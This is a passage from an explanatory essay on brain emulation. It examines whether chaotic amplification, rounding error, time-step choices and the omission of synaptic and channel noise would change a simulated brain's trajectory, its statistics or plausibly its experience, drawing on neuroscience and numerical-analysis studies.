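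The experiment confirms that a few spikes in one cell can affect many others in an awake animal. It doesn't measure how long the network's trajectory stays altered, because the result is an average over many trials. If an extra spike adds activity in some neurons on one trial and in others on the next, the lasting changes average out, and only the brief response shared across trials remains. The experiment also added up to about seven spikes, a much larger disturbance than a rounding error.

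### Reliable responses to touch

Some of the variability that researchers attribute to noise may come from things they haven't measured. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) trained mice to find a pole with a single whisker. They filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames per second while recording from 31 neurons in the patch of layer 4 that receives that whisker's signals from the thalamus.

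They measured variability with the Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. Spikes that occur independently at random give a value of 1. When the team counted spikes over whole trials, regardless of what the whisker was doing, the average was 6.57. When they counted only in a 10-millisecond window after touches of similar speed and force, it fell to 0.54. A neuron that averages 0.7 spikes per touch must sometimes fire and sometimes not, so its Fano factor can't be zero. Most of the neurons came close to the lowest value possible for their average.

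Hires and colleagues concluded that models of the cortex should not aim to produce intrinsically noisy activity. Their conclusion is a serious objection to treating every irregular spike as a product of chaos. Anaesthesia could also have made earlier recordings from the same region more variable, because it causes slow rhythms that were absent in the active mice.

The finding is compatible with strong amplification elsewhere. Layer 4 gets its outside input mainly from the senses, and the low variability appeared in the milliseconds after a sharp touch, when Nolte's model also becomes more reliable. In layer 5, touch explained only 24% of spikes, compared with about 71% in layer 4. Hires and colleagues suspect that the remaining layer 5 spikes would also look orderly if someone could record all the inputs to those neurons. Even then, the inputs from other brain areas would be part of the brain's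 own activity, so a small change in them could still spread.

### Irregular networks that erase small errors

Mathematical work on simplified networks has shown that neurons can fire irregularly without the network being chaotic. Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2013), in *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*, studied networks in which a constant outside drive pushes every neuron towards its threshold and inhibition from the other neurons pushes it back. The neurons fire at irregular times, but if all the connections are inhibitory and act quickly, a small enough disturbance shrinks.

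The reason lies in what happens when a spike arrives. Suppose a neuron in one run is ahead of the same neuron in another run by a time Δ, and the neuron that sends it a spike is ahead by Δ′. After the spike arrives, the receiving neuron is ahead by

c Δ + (1 − c) Δ′

where c depends on the neuron's state and the strength of the connection. For an inhibitory spike, c lies between 0 and 1, so the result is a weighted average. If Δ is 0.05 milliseconds, Δ′ is 0.01 and c is 0.8, the new difference is 0.042. An average can never exceed the larger of its two ingredients, so no timing error in the network can outgrow the largest one at the start. An excitatory spike in the same model makes c greater than 1. With c at 1.2, the new difference is 0.058 milliseconds, which is larger than either of the original two.

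*Stable Irregular Dynamics in Complex Neural Networks* (2007) proves that a small enough disturbance in an inhibitory network never changes the order of the spikes. Jahnke and colleagues later found that this stability survives a few excitatory connections and moderately slow synapses. With enough excitation, or slow enough synapses, the network becomes chaotic. Its firing is irregular whether it is stable or chaotic.

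A stable network can still be very sensitive to a single spike. Monteforte and Wolf (2012), in *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, studied inhibitory networks whose Lyapunov exponents were all negative, apart from the zero exponent for a shift in time. Small disturbances died out, but stopping one spike from reaching its targets typically sent the network onto a different trajectory. They attribute this to a narrow tube of nearby states surrounding each stable trajectory. A disturbance fades if the network stays within the tube, but if it pushes the network into another tube, the new trajectory rapidly diverges from the original.

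A preprint of this work, Monteforte and Wolf's *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), describes how a network compensates for a missing spike. The neurons it would have inhibited fire slightly more, their spikes inhibit others, and the network soon produces about one extra spike to replace it. The average firing rate returns to normal almost immediately, but the detailed pattern of spikes diverges within milliseconds from what it would have been. Even one synapse failing to transmit one spike can push the network out of its tube.

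Such a network keeps erasing rounding errors as long as they stay well inside the tube, so the simulation can follow the exact trajectory indefinitely. Extra digits could then prevent divergence, not just delay it, by making the errors small enough never to leave the tube. The time step would also need care, because rounding spike times to whole steps can erase the order of two close spikes, and the stability proof assumes that the order doesn't change. Monteforte and Wolf avoided this problem by calculating the exact time of every spike.

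The tubes get narrower as networks grow. Their typical radius is proportional to 1/(ν√(KN)), where ν is the average firing rate, N the number of neurons and K the average number of inputs to each, so KN is the total number of connections. The preprint's main measurements of the tubes used a network with 10 million connections. At the same firing rate, a network with the 100 trillion synapses of Feng and colleagues' human model would have tubes about 3,200 times narrower. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit precision makes the spacing between representable numbers about 540 million times smaller. Rounding might therefore remain manageable even at that size if a human brain were an inhibitory network of this kind.

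Real cortex almost certainly differs from an inhibitory network of integrate-and-fire neurons, because it has many excitatory connections and its neurons lack the model's sharp mathematical threshold. Near the threshold, a real neuron's voltage starts to rise on its own, and small differences grow during this rise. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, included this rise in a similar inhibitory network and found that the network was chaotic. Adding excitatory neurons made the chaos stronger. The choice of neuron model can therefore determine whether the computer's small errors grow or vanish, so an integrate-and-fire simulation may react to rounding quite differently from the brain it represents.

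Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied the sharpness of the voltage upswing that begins a spike. A sharper upswing makes a neuron more unstable while it lasts, but it ends sooner, so another neuron's spike is less likely to arrive during it. As they increased the sharpness, the largest Lyapunov exponent first rose and then fell. The networks became sparsely chaotic, with long, nearly stable periods and short bursts in which a few neurons strongly amplified differences. Inhibitory networks eventually became stable, though larger ones needed a sharper upswing. Networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the upswing was. The firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed.

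Engelken and colleagues think that real cortical neurons are in the sparse regime. If so, the steady growth in the table above is a simplification. A rounding error could remain harmless for some time and then grow a great deal in one burst, so it would be hard to predict when a simulation will leave its trajectory.

### A second run of the living brain

The evidence is strongest for amplification of single spikes, which London and colleagues found in living rats and which appears even in the stable models. Nolte's simulations make it likely that cortex also amplifies disturbances as small as a rounding error, but no experiment has shown this in a living brain. A digital simulation of a person's brain should still diverge from the original, probably within a second, because its synapses would fail at different moments.

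If someone could restore a living brain to the exact state it was in a minute ago and let it continue, it too would diverge from its original activity. Its synapses would fail at different moments the second time, as they do in Nolte's model when the seed changes. If the model is right about cortex, half of the eventual voltage difference between the two runs would appear within about 20 milliseconds, before a 32-bit rounding error in the table had grown to even a thousandth of a millivolt. A simulation's mismatch with the original's exact spikes therefore doesn't show that the arithmetic has failed, although numerical error could still change the network's dynamical regime.

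The same surroundings would keep the two runs similar only for a while. Nolte and colleagues gave their model the same whisker signals on every trial, whatever its neurons did. But a person's brain partly controls its own input by moving the eyes, reaching for things and speaking. Once the simulated person looks out of the window in one run but not the other, the two runs receive different signals.

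## Can numerical error change how a simulated network behaves overall?

Two runs of a chaotic network can have unrelated spikes but the same average firing rates and rhythms, provided that both stay on the same attractor and, given enough time, spend the same share of their time in each region of it. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) illustrates this with the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. A hundred programs may give a hundred different values for its variable x at time 100, yet the long-run average of x² may be the same in all of them. Simulations of turbulence and molecules rely on such averages being right, and so does a simulated brain if it is to stay in the right dynamical regime after its trajectory has diverged from the original's.

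The argument fails if numerical error moves the network to a different attractor or changes how much time the network spends in each part of the correct one.

### Shadowing

A computed trajectory contains a small error at every step, so it is not an exact solution of the model's equations. But there may be an exact solution that starts from a slightly different point and stays close to the computed one throughout. Mathematicians call this shadowing.

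A very simple chaotic rule shows how it works. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. It is chaotic because a small difference between two starting numbers doubles at every step. Now suppose a computer makes an error e₀ in the first step, e₁ in the second, and so on. The shadowing trajectory starts at a distance of

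e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + …

from the computed one. The first step doubles this distance to e₀ + e₁/2 + e₂/4 + …, but the computed number has also shifted by e₀, so that term cancels. The same thing happens at every later step. If no single error exceeds one millionth, the sum never does either, and the true trajectory stays within a millionth of the computed one forever (counting 0 and 1 as the same point).

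Mathematicians can guarantee shadowing for uniformly hyperbolic systems. In these, the directions in which differences grow are clearly separate from those in which they shrink, and the number of each is the same everywhere on the attractor. Most chaotic attractors of physical interest are not uniformly hyperbolic, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020). If a growing and a shrinking direction only line up in places, a shadow may still last a long time. The failure is more serious when the number of growing directions varies from place to place. Shadows may then be too short to validate a computed trajectory, according to *Periodic orbit analysis at the onset of the unstable dimension variability* (2009).

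*Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems* describes this failure in coupled chaotic systems and concludes that researchers should expect only statistical predictions, such as averages, from such models. Even those predictions may be unreliable, since *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) cites a system with only two degrees of freedom in which extremely small numerical noise could cause errors in the averages several orders of magnitude larger than the noise. If cortical networks have long stable periods broken by short bursts of growth, as Engelken and colleagues think, their number of growing directions probably varies too, so it would be unwise to rely on shadowing in a simulated brain.

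### A true trajectory with the wrong statistics

Even perfect shadowing would not settle whether numerical error changes a network's overall behavior. A simple example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and deletes the one that lands before the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1, then 0. A computer that stores 53 binary digits after the point reaches zero within 53 steps and stays there. With unlimited digits, almost every starting number would produce values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2.

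Floating-point numbers can last somewhat longer, because very small ones have digits further to the right, but more digits only delay the collapse. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, found that the last of the 32-bit numbers reached zero after 149 steps.

The computer doubles each stored number exactly, so it makes no arithmetic error here. As Boghosian and colleagues point out, the computed sequence is itself a true trajectory, so it has a perfect shadow. But it starts from a number with finitely many binary digits. The computer can store only such numbers, and they make up a vanishingly small share of the interval. Shadowing guarantees that some true trajectory lies nearby, but that trajectory may be very untypical.

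Rounding errors can even help. In *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) ran the doubling rule in a logarithmic number format, in which subtraction usually needs rounding. The rounding kept supplying new digits, so the numbers no longer collapsed to zero.

### Errors that are harder to notice

Boghosian and colleagues were more worried about plausible but wrong results than about a simulation stuck at zero, which is obviously broken. They replaced the 2 in the doubling rule with other multipliers and followed every one of the roughly one billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1. A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state repeats everything that followed, so each number eventually led into a loop. They averaged over the loops to get the result that an ideal simulation would reach with unlimited time and unlimited starting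 points.

Boghosian and colleagues compared the computed averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ with the exact ones. The largest errors were about 2.5% with a multiplier of 5/4, 7.5% with 3/2 and 14% with 4/3. With 3/2, the computed rule had only ten loops, the longest with 11,050 steps, whereas the exact rule has infinitely many loops. They suspected that extra digits would not fix the problem and that it would be worse in more complex systems.

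Klöwer's team, which also included Coveney, disagreed on both points. For multipliers between 1 and 2, higher precision always improved the statistics, and 64-bit results were close to the exact ones. The team found the collapse that higher precision can't prevent only for 2 and other even whole numbers. It then tested the Lorenz 1996 system, a toy model of the atmosphere with an adjustable number of variables. With 16-bit numbers and four variables, the longest loop the team found had 6,756 steps. With five variables it had 294,995, and with nine it had about 33 billion. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, 33 billion steps would cover 38 days of simulated brain activity.

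Each added variable made the loops roughly 16 to 128 times longer. Klöwer and colleagues extrapolated that a loop would last around 10^100,000 steps with a million variables, so a large simulation would end long before it repeated itself. Using 16 bits instead of 64 also made almost no difference to the model's statistics. These results are reassuring for a simulated brain with billions of neurons, but the team cautioned that the chaos in the Lorenz 1996 system is unusually uniform and that other systems may behave less well.

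A simulation's statistics can also go wrong long before it repeats. Rounding sometimes sends two different numbers to the same value, and from then on their trajectories are identical. Ah-Weng and Coveney studied this in the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After 100 steps with 32-bit numbers, the program could reach fewer than a million of its original billion values. When the runs began from evenly spread numbers, their average distribution came closest to the correct one after 95 steps, and its long-run error was about 200 times larger than at that point. An extra digit can also increase the error, which was about six times larger in the long run with 24 significant digits than with 23.

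Stochastic rounding did not reliably reduce the error. In a version of the doubling rule with a multiplier of about 1.618, it made the final error 165 times smaller with 24 digits but 2.4 times larger with 11. At low precision, the random rounding eventually takes the number to zero, where it stays. Similarly, once all the neurons in a spiking network are silent, they remain silent unless something outside the network drives them to threshold.

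These maps have one variable and a brain has billions, so the percentages don't apply to a brain. But the results make short tests less convincing, because a simulated brain might have the right statistics for its first ten seconds and drift away from them over a year.

### Artificial synchrony

Spiking networks pose a problem that smooth equations don't, because a neuron's voltage jumps when it fires. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) showed in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* that large networks need very small time steps to reproduce synchrony correctly under Euler's method. A second-order Runge-Kutta method also needed very small steps, although it is normally much more accurate because it samples the rate of change twice per step.

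Suppose two identical neurons with the same input cross their thresholds at 42.1 and 42.9 milliseconds. A program that uses 1-millisecond steps and handles spikes only at the end of each step resets both to the same voltage at 43 milliseconds. They then fire together until their inputs differ. Their spikes also reach their target neurons at the same time, which makes those neurons more likely to fire together.

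Hansel and colleagues proposed a simple correction to the standard methods, interpolating the spike time and adjusting the neuron's voltage after the reset to match. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, note that Shelley independently developed the same modification to avoid the errors that come from resetting the voltage after a spike.

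The documentation for NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking networks, includes an example that reproduces the effect. Its measure of synchrony is the variance of the average voltage across all neurons, divided by the typical variance of a single neuron's voltage. This ratio is 1 if all the voltages move in unison, and about 0.001 for a thousand independent neurons, because their fluctuations mostly cancel in the average.

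### A rhythm that came from the time step

A model by Eugene Izhikevich, who also devised the two-variable neuron in the SpiNNaker rounding tests, provides the clearest case of a numerical choice changing how a network behaves overall. It has 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each with 100 outgoing connections, and its excitatory synapses change with use. Over five simulated hours, it develops polychronous groups, Izhikevich's term for sets of neurons whose connection delays make them fire in a fixed, repeatable sequence. He linked these groups to attention and consciousness, among other functions.

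Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, rebuilt the model in NEST. Although they had the original source code, their first attempt produced a different rhythm and almost no groups. To match every spike, they also had to copy the order of the arithmetic, replacing 0.04v² + 5v with (0.04v + 5)v. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds them differently. Before this change, the original program and theirs could agree on every spike for several simulated hours and then diverge completely. They probably agreed for so long because spikes could occur only at whole milliseconds, so a tiny voltage error usually didn't change when a neuron fired.

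Pauli and colleagues ran the exact copy with 100 different seeds. The network settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles per second in 87 runs and about 40 in the other 13. The original publication had not reported the slower rhythm. The team then wrote a second version based on the same concepts, but with more standard synapse calculations and NEST's own random numbers. This version also produced both rhythms, but the faster one appeared in only 14 runs and the slower one in 86. The team didn't establish which difference between the programs caused this reversal.

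They also tested the time step. Izhikevich's original program updated its neurons once per millisecond with a form of Euler's method, which was so unstable that voltages often reached 1,000 millivolts. One new version calculated the voltages in steps of 0.1 milliseconds but still allowed spikes only at whole milliseconds. Another used steps of 0.1 milliseconds for everything, including connection delays. They adjusted the synapses so that an incoming spike had a comparable effect in all three versions. This comparison covers the program in its slower rhythm.

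| Measure | 1 ms for everything | 0.1 ms for voltages, 1 ms for spikes | 0.1 ms for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (spikes per second) | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Irregularity of intervals between spikes | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Main rhythm (cycles per second) | 40 | 27 | 25 |
| Fano factor of the network's spike count, 0.5 ms bins | 12.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Polychronous groups | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

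The firing rates and irregularity are similar in all three columns, so checking only those would not have revealed a problem with the original program. But inaccurate voltages produced its 40-cycle rhythm, and most of its groups existed because the program confined spikes to whole milliseconds. The number of groups also depends heavily on the minimum length a sequence must have to be counted, but Pauli and colleagues applied the same criterion to each version.

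This kind of error could matter for a simulated brain. The equations and wiring were essentially the same, but a coarse time step produced an almost thirtyfold increase in a feature that its discoverer had connected with consciousness. However, the 1-millisecond step was ten times the usual length, and the stepping method was poor.

### When the statistics survive

The results look much better with 0.1-millisecond steps and careful arithmetic. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) simulated the square millimetre of cortex that Schöfmann and colleagues later used, with about 300 million synapses. They ran it on SpiNNaker, with 32-bit fixed-point numbers for the neurons and 16-bit ones for the connection strengths, and in NEST, with 64-bit floating point. The reference was a third set of runs, in which NEST interpolated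 the exact spike times.

Each run simulated ten seconds of activity, and the team discarded the first second. For eight groups of neurons, it compared the distributions of firing rates, spike-interval irregularity, and correlations between pairs of neurons. SpiNNaker's results differed from the reference about as much as two reference runs with different random seeds differed from each other. Single neurons fired slightly early on SpiNNaker and slightly late in ordinary NEST runs, but neither error had much effect on the network.

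The comparison was lenient in one respect, because each new seed changed the network's connections as well as the starting voltages and random input. SpiNNaker therefore came as close to the reference as a differently wired piece of cortex of the same type would have. A scanned person's wiring is fixed, so a test of that person's simulation should change only the noise between runs. This would probably make smaller numerical effects visible.

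Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, tested the effect of reducing only the precision of the connection strengths. They simulated 15 minutes of activity in the same model of cortex, restricting the strengths to a limited set of values and keeping 64-bit numbers for everything else. Simply rounding the strengths generally distorted the firing statistics. The statistics did not change when the team chose the values so that each neuron's total input kept the same mean and variance.

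Suppose a programmer rounded the model's connection strengths to the nearest multiple of 50 picoamperes. The excitatory connections have an average strength of 87.8 picoamperes, with a standard deviation of 8.8. About 93% of them would become 100 and most of the rest would become 50, raising the average to about 96. The inhibitory connections average −351, with a standard deviation of 35, which is wide enough for the rounding errors to cancel. Excitation would then be nearly 10% too strong, while inhibition would be unchanged. A neuron with thousands of inputs can tolerate large independent errors in each of them, but not a shift in the balance between excitation and inhibition.

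In networks whose neurons varied enough in their number of inputs, Dasbach and colleagues could replace every connection strength with the average for its type and still get the right firing statistics. This is a useful way to save computer memory in a model of generic cortex. In a simulation of a particular person's brain, it would erase whatever that person had learned through changes in those strengths, and the firing statistics would not reveal the loss.

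### Could a changed regime affect consciousness?

One proposal ties consciousness to dynamics near the edge of chaos, which numerical error can disturb. This edge is the boundary where the largest Lyapunov exponent passes from negative to positive, so that small differences neither shrink nor grow quickly. Toker and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, analysed electrical recordings of the cortex in a range of brain states. They found that activity was close to this boundary in conscious states and moved away from it in unconsciousness. They also suggested that the distance from the boundary could help doctors assess patients with disorders of consciousness, such as those who remain unresponsive after a brain injury.

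A 2024 study by Toker's group extended the finding to the thalamus. Activity in both regions was near the edge of chaos during waking, moved away from it under anaesthesia, and became locked in repeating cycles during seizures, according to the review *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*. Another review, *From structure to experience*, reports that the brain also seems to move away from a critical point in deep sleep. It adds that psychedelic drugs may bring the brain closer to that point and so make experience richer, but only a few studies have examined this.

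If waking brains operate near the edge of chaos, small systematic errors matter more. A network far inside the chaotic region would stay chaotic if its excitation were a few per cent too strong, but one near the edge might cross it. Numerical errors can turn chaos into repetition in simple systems, as when the chaotic behaviour of Klöwer's logistic map broke down into short loops with 16-bit numbers. Nobody has shown that realistic rounding or time steps move a brain-sized network across the edge.

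The evidence about consciousness is correlational, and anaesthetics and seizures change many other things in the brain. The 2022 finding concerns slow activity, and Toker's published code for it includes a step for choosing which fast frequencies to filter out before testing for chaos. Such recordings combine signals from many neurons, so they may look nearly stable while the individual spikes are strongly chaotic, as in Nolte's model. Researchers have not yet measured closeness to the edge directly in thalamic recordings from patients with lasting disorders of consciousness. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework* notes that some unresponsive people are conscious, which makes it hard to label brain states correctly.

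If a simulated brain left the edge of chaos, a functionalist would therefore have a reason, though a fairly weak one, to worry about its experience. Even if it stayed there, it could lack something else that consciousness requires.

### What a convergence test should compare

A convergence test repeats a simulation with shorter steps and more digits to see whether the results stop changing. Since individual spikes will not match, a test of a simulated brain should compare at least these features instead:

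- The distribution of firing rates in each region and cell type. An average can look normal when some neurons are silent and others are overactive.
- The irregularity of each neuron's spikes.
- Correlations between neurons and the synchrony of the whole network, including in bins shorter than the longest time step under test. In Pauli's 1-millisecond bins, the Fano factors were 2.2 and 1.9, and the artificial synchrony was barely visible.
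- The strength and frequency of the network's rhythms.
- How often each dynamical regime occurs over many seeds, and how long it lasts.
- The response to repeated sensory input, and the speed at which a small disturbance grows or fades.
- The strengths of individual synapses after a long period of learning, together with tests of old and new memories.
- All of the above early and late in a long run, in case the statistics drift.

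Running the same simulation with different random seeds shows how much a statistic varies because of noise. If halving the time step changes the statistic no more than a new seed does, the numerical error is probably small compared with that variation. The comparison requires many runs, because two runs of Izhikevich's model can end up in different rhythms even with identical arithmetic.

The more accurate runs must also be accurate enough to serve as a reference. Shortening the time steps alone can leave a neuron stuck below its threshold, so the tester has to store numbers with more digits as the steps get shorter.

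## What is lost if the brain's noise is left out?

Shorter time steps and more digits bring a simulation closer to its equations, but they can't restore randomness that the equations leave out. In the fly models, every synapse transmits every signal. Knowing where the brain's noise comes from helps in judging whether that matters.

### Three sources of noise

The largest source of noise is the synapse, as in Nolte and colleagues' model. When a spike reaches the end of an axon, calcium flows in and may cause a vesicle, a tiny bubble holding about 2,000 transmitter molecules, to fuse with the cell's membrane and release them. At many small synapses, one spike releases either one vesicle or none. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the probability of release at 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the brain, with experiments in living animals pointing to the low end. The effect of a release also varies,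 because vesicles differ in their contents and the receptors on the other side respond partly by chance. Vesicles also sometimes empty when no spike has arrived.

The second source of noise is the ion channels. Each channel is a protein that flips between open and closed, and the membrane's voltage affects the odds of a flip but doesn't determine when it happens. A large neuron has so many channels that their fluctuations mostly cancel, but the timing of a spike depends on the much smaller number that are open near the threshold. O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels to neuronal noise*, point out that these fluctuations can trigger spikes spontaneously and that theorists disagree about which type of channel contributes most. The effect is greatest in thin axons. Below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, single sodium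 channels would set off so many false spikes that the axon couldn't carry a signal.

Singh and Levy calculated that thermal fluctuation, the third source of noise, has little direct effect on the voltage. But heat also causes the other two, because the random motion of molecules opens and closes the channels and scatters the transmitter.

### Why an average is not a substitute

A programmer who wants a deterministic model could replace each noisy quantity with its average. A synapse that releases transmitter 30% of the time, raising the voltage by 1 millivolt when it does, would instead raise it by 0.3 millivolts every time. Over a long period, the total input would be the same.

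Replacing a synapse's random release with its average effect would change how often the neuron fires. Suppose ten synapses receive a spike together, each releases transmitter with probability 0.3, and each release adds 1 millivolt. The neuron needs 5 millivolts to reach its threshold. The averaged synapses always supply 3 millivolts, so the neuron never fires. With random release, at least five synapses succeed about 15% of the time, and the neuron then fires. Averaging can also make a neuron too reliable. If the release probability were 0.6, the averaged neuron would fire every time and the noisy one only about 83% of the time.

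The same thing happens across a population. Suppose the voltages in a large group of neurons follow a bell curve, with a mean 2 millivolts below threshold and a standard deviation of 2 millivolts. About 16% of the cells are then above threshold at any moment. (Real neurons reset after firing, so this isn't a firing rate.) If the programmer removes the noise and leaves every cell at the mean, none are above threshold. When extra input raises the mean by 1 millivolt, the share above threshold rises to 31% in the noisy group but stays at zero in the noise-free group. Another 2 millivolts raises it to 69% with noise and 100% without. Noise therefore lets a population of all-or-nothing cells respond gradually to changes in input.

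The average of a function's outputs equals its output for the average input only if the function is a straight line, and a threshold is a sudden jump.

The example assumes that physical noise causes the whole 2-millivolt spread. In a working network, much of the spread comes from the irregular firing of other neurons, which might continue without any physical noise.

### Weak signals and stochastic resonance

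Noise can also make a weak signal easier to detect, an effect called stochastic resonance. It needs only a threshold, a signal too weak to reach it, and noise. Suppose a neuron sits 3 millivolts below threshold without the signal and 1 millivolt below with it. The table shows how often random fluctuations would carry the voltage over the threshold in each case.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Above threshold with signal | Above threshold without signal | Difference |
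|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mV | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.5 mV | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 2 mV | 31% | 7% | 24 points |
| 10 mV | 46% | 38% | 8 points |

With no noise, the rest of the brain can't detect the signal. With too much, the neuron crosses its threshold almost as often without the signal as with it. The difference between these two rates is greatest when the noise is about 1.9 millivolts. Experimenters look for this rise and fall, an inverted U, as the signature of the effect.

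*Ubiquitous Crossmodal Stochastic Resonance in Humans* reported in 2008 that hearing noise made it easier for people to detect weak stimuli in other senses, including touch, vision and the sense of the body's position. *Stochastic resonance enhances the rate of evidence accumulation during combined brain stimulation and perceptual decision-making* later reported that applying noise to the brain itself helped people gather visual evidence faster.

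The effect is unreliable. Rufener, Kauk and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistent effects of stochastic resonance on human auditory processing*, noted that the hearing benefits reported earlier were small, came from small samples and didn't follow the inverted U. Their own two studies gave inconsistent results. All of these experiments add noise to a brain that is already noisy. They suggest that some people's senses have slightly less noise than is best for detecting a faint stimulus, but nobody has removed a person's neural noise to see what is lost.

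### Switching between two ways of seeing

Some images can be seen in two ways. A line drawing of a cube can seem to face up or down, and when each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one and then the other. The experience switches at irregular intervals, typically of a few seconds, even though the image stays the same.

Most models explain this with two groups of neurons, one for each interpretation, that inhibit each other. The active group keeps the other quiet, so each interpretation is an attractor. The active group's firing gradually weakens, which is known as adaptation, and eventually the other group takes over. In most early models, adaptation caused the switches and noise only made their timing less regular. *Noise-induced alternations in attractor models of perceptual bistability*, published by Moreno-Bote and colleagues in 2007, describes a spiking network in which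 noise causes the switches. Adaptation still weakens the active group, but not enough to cause a switch on its own, so the model never switches without noise.

Adaptation still matters in this model, because only a precise balance between it and noise gives realistic viewing times. The review *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* cites a similar finding by Pastukhov and colleagues, who fitted a model to human data on switching. The best settings fell in a small region where neither adaptation nor noise dominates. In the model, perception in that region is stable but still sensitive to changes in the input. *A Common Neurodynamical Mechanism Could Mediate Externally Induced and Intrinsically Generated Transitions in Visual Awareness* (Panagiotaropoulos, Kapoor and colleagues, 2013) used a competition model of this kind to study both spontaneous switches and those that an experimenter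 triggers.

If Moreno-Bote's model is right, a simulated person without noise might look at the cube and see it face the same way indefinitely. If adaptation is the main cause of the flips, the cube would appear to flip at nearly regular intervals. Either would change the person's experience slightly, though they would still see a cube. But these models add noise as a random input to a small network, so they don't show whether the fluctuations in a real brain come from unreliable synapses or from the deterministic activity of other regions. A simulation without noise would lose only the fluctuations that come from unreliable synapses.

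### Which stimuli become conscious

Global workspace theory offers a bolder link between fluctuations and consciousness. In this theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections broadcast it across the brain. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, modelled this process in a simplified network with four levels of cortical areas. A very brief stimulus sent a short pulse of activity up through the levels and then died out. A slightly longer one triggered what they call ignition, in which the higher areas sent activity back down and the whole assembly fired together for 200 to 300 milliseconds. They propose that ignition corresponds to conscious access.

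The network was active even without a stimulus, and this spontaneous activity determined whether a borderline stimulus caused an ignition. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. It sometimes caused a full ignition and sometimes none, with few results in between. Ignition was more likely if the stimulus arrived when the ongoing rhythm in the lowest area had brought the neurons closer to threshold. The network could also ignite on its own, and a stimulus that arrived during such an episode failed to cause an ignition. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which someone absorbed in a task or a thought doesn't notice an obvious object.

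This simulation had no noise, so it doesn't show that noise controls access to consciousness. Its spontaneous activity came from neurons that oscillate by themselves, and the network's state when the stimulus arrived fully determined the outcome of each trial. This let Dehaene and Changeux rerun the same stretch of activity with a stimulus inserted at different moments. They also tried neurons that don't oscillate but have randomly varying thresholds, as well as a mixture of the two types, and saw few differences. The model needs ongoing activity, but it works about equally well whether that activity comes from random variation or a deterministic rhythm.

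### Does learning need analog noise?

In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores accepts that a mind could run on something other than a brain, but argues that a digital computer can't supply the right kind of noise. Sandberg and Bostrom had argued that the brain's continuous quantities give it no advantage over a digital computer, since noise blurs them anyway. Shores replies, in an "argument for noise", that the blurring is itself useful.

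The argument is that an emulation needs analog noise to learn and adapt like a person. A brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and small random errors help it find settings it would not otherwise have tried. Analog errors vary continuously, so they offer an unlimited range of alternatives, whereas digital errors can only jump between fixed values. As evidence for the advantage of analog errors, Shores cites a 1991 paper by A. F. Murray on learning in neural network circuits as finding analog noise significantly more effective than digital noise.

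The first step is plausible, since Hopkins and colleagues cite artificial networks in which random rounding helped learning. But those networks were digital, so they are evidence against the need for analog noise.

The second step depends on how coarse the digital values are. Murray's network apparently used numbers of 8 or 16 bits, which allow 256 or 65,536 different values. A 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion, and a programmer can keep adding digits until the gaps between values are far smaller than the random errors. It is hard to see how a synapse could explore better with a random change of 0.01234567891 units than with one of 0.01234568. If the randomness must be physical, a programmer could connect the computer to a device that measures it, and such devices have existed for decades. Shores's argument is therefore a reason to include noise in the learning rule, but not a reason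 to think that a digital computer can't include it.

### Networks that generate their own variability

A simulated network can still fire irregularly without physical noise. Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015), in *Where’s the Noise?*, built a deterministic network of 200 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons. Connections grew stronger when one neuron fired just before another, and each excitatory neuron slowly adjusted its threshold to keep its firing rate near a target. After the network had learned sequences of inputs, its neurons fired as irregularly as if their spikes were random.

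The network also reproduced several findings that researchers often attribute to noise. Its responses became less variable when a stimulus appeared, as they do in monkeys. Hartmann and colleagues also modelled an experiment in which people looked at an ambiguous picture of a face or a vase. Activity in a face-sensitive region before the picture appeared predicted which one people would report. The network's activity before an ambiguous stimulus also predicted its choice. Adding noise that disturbed up to 10% of the activity made no relevant difference.

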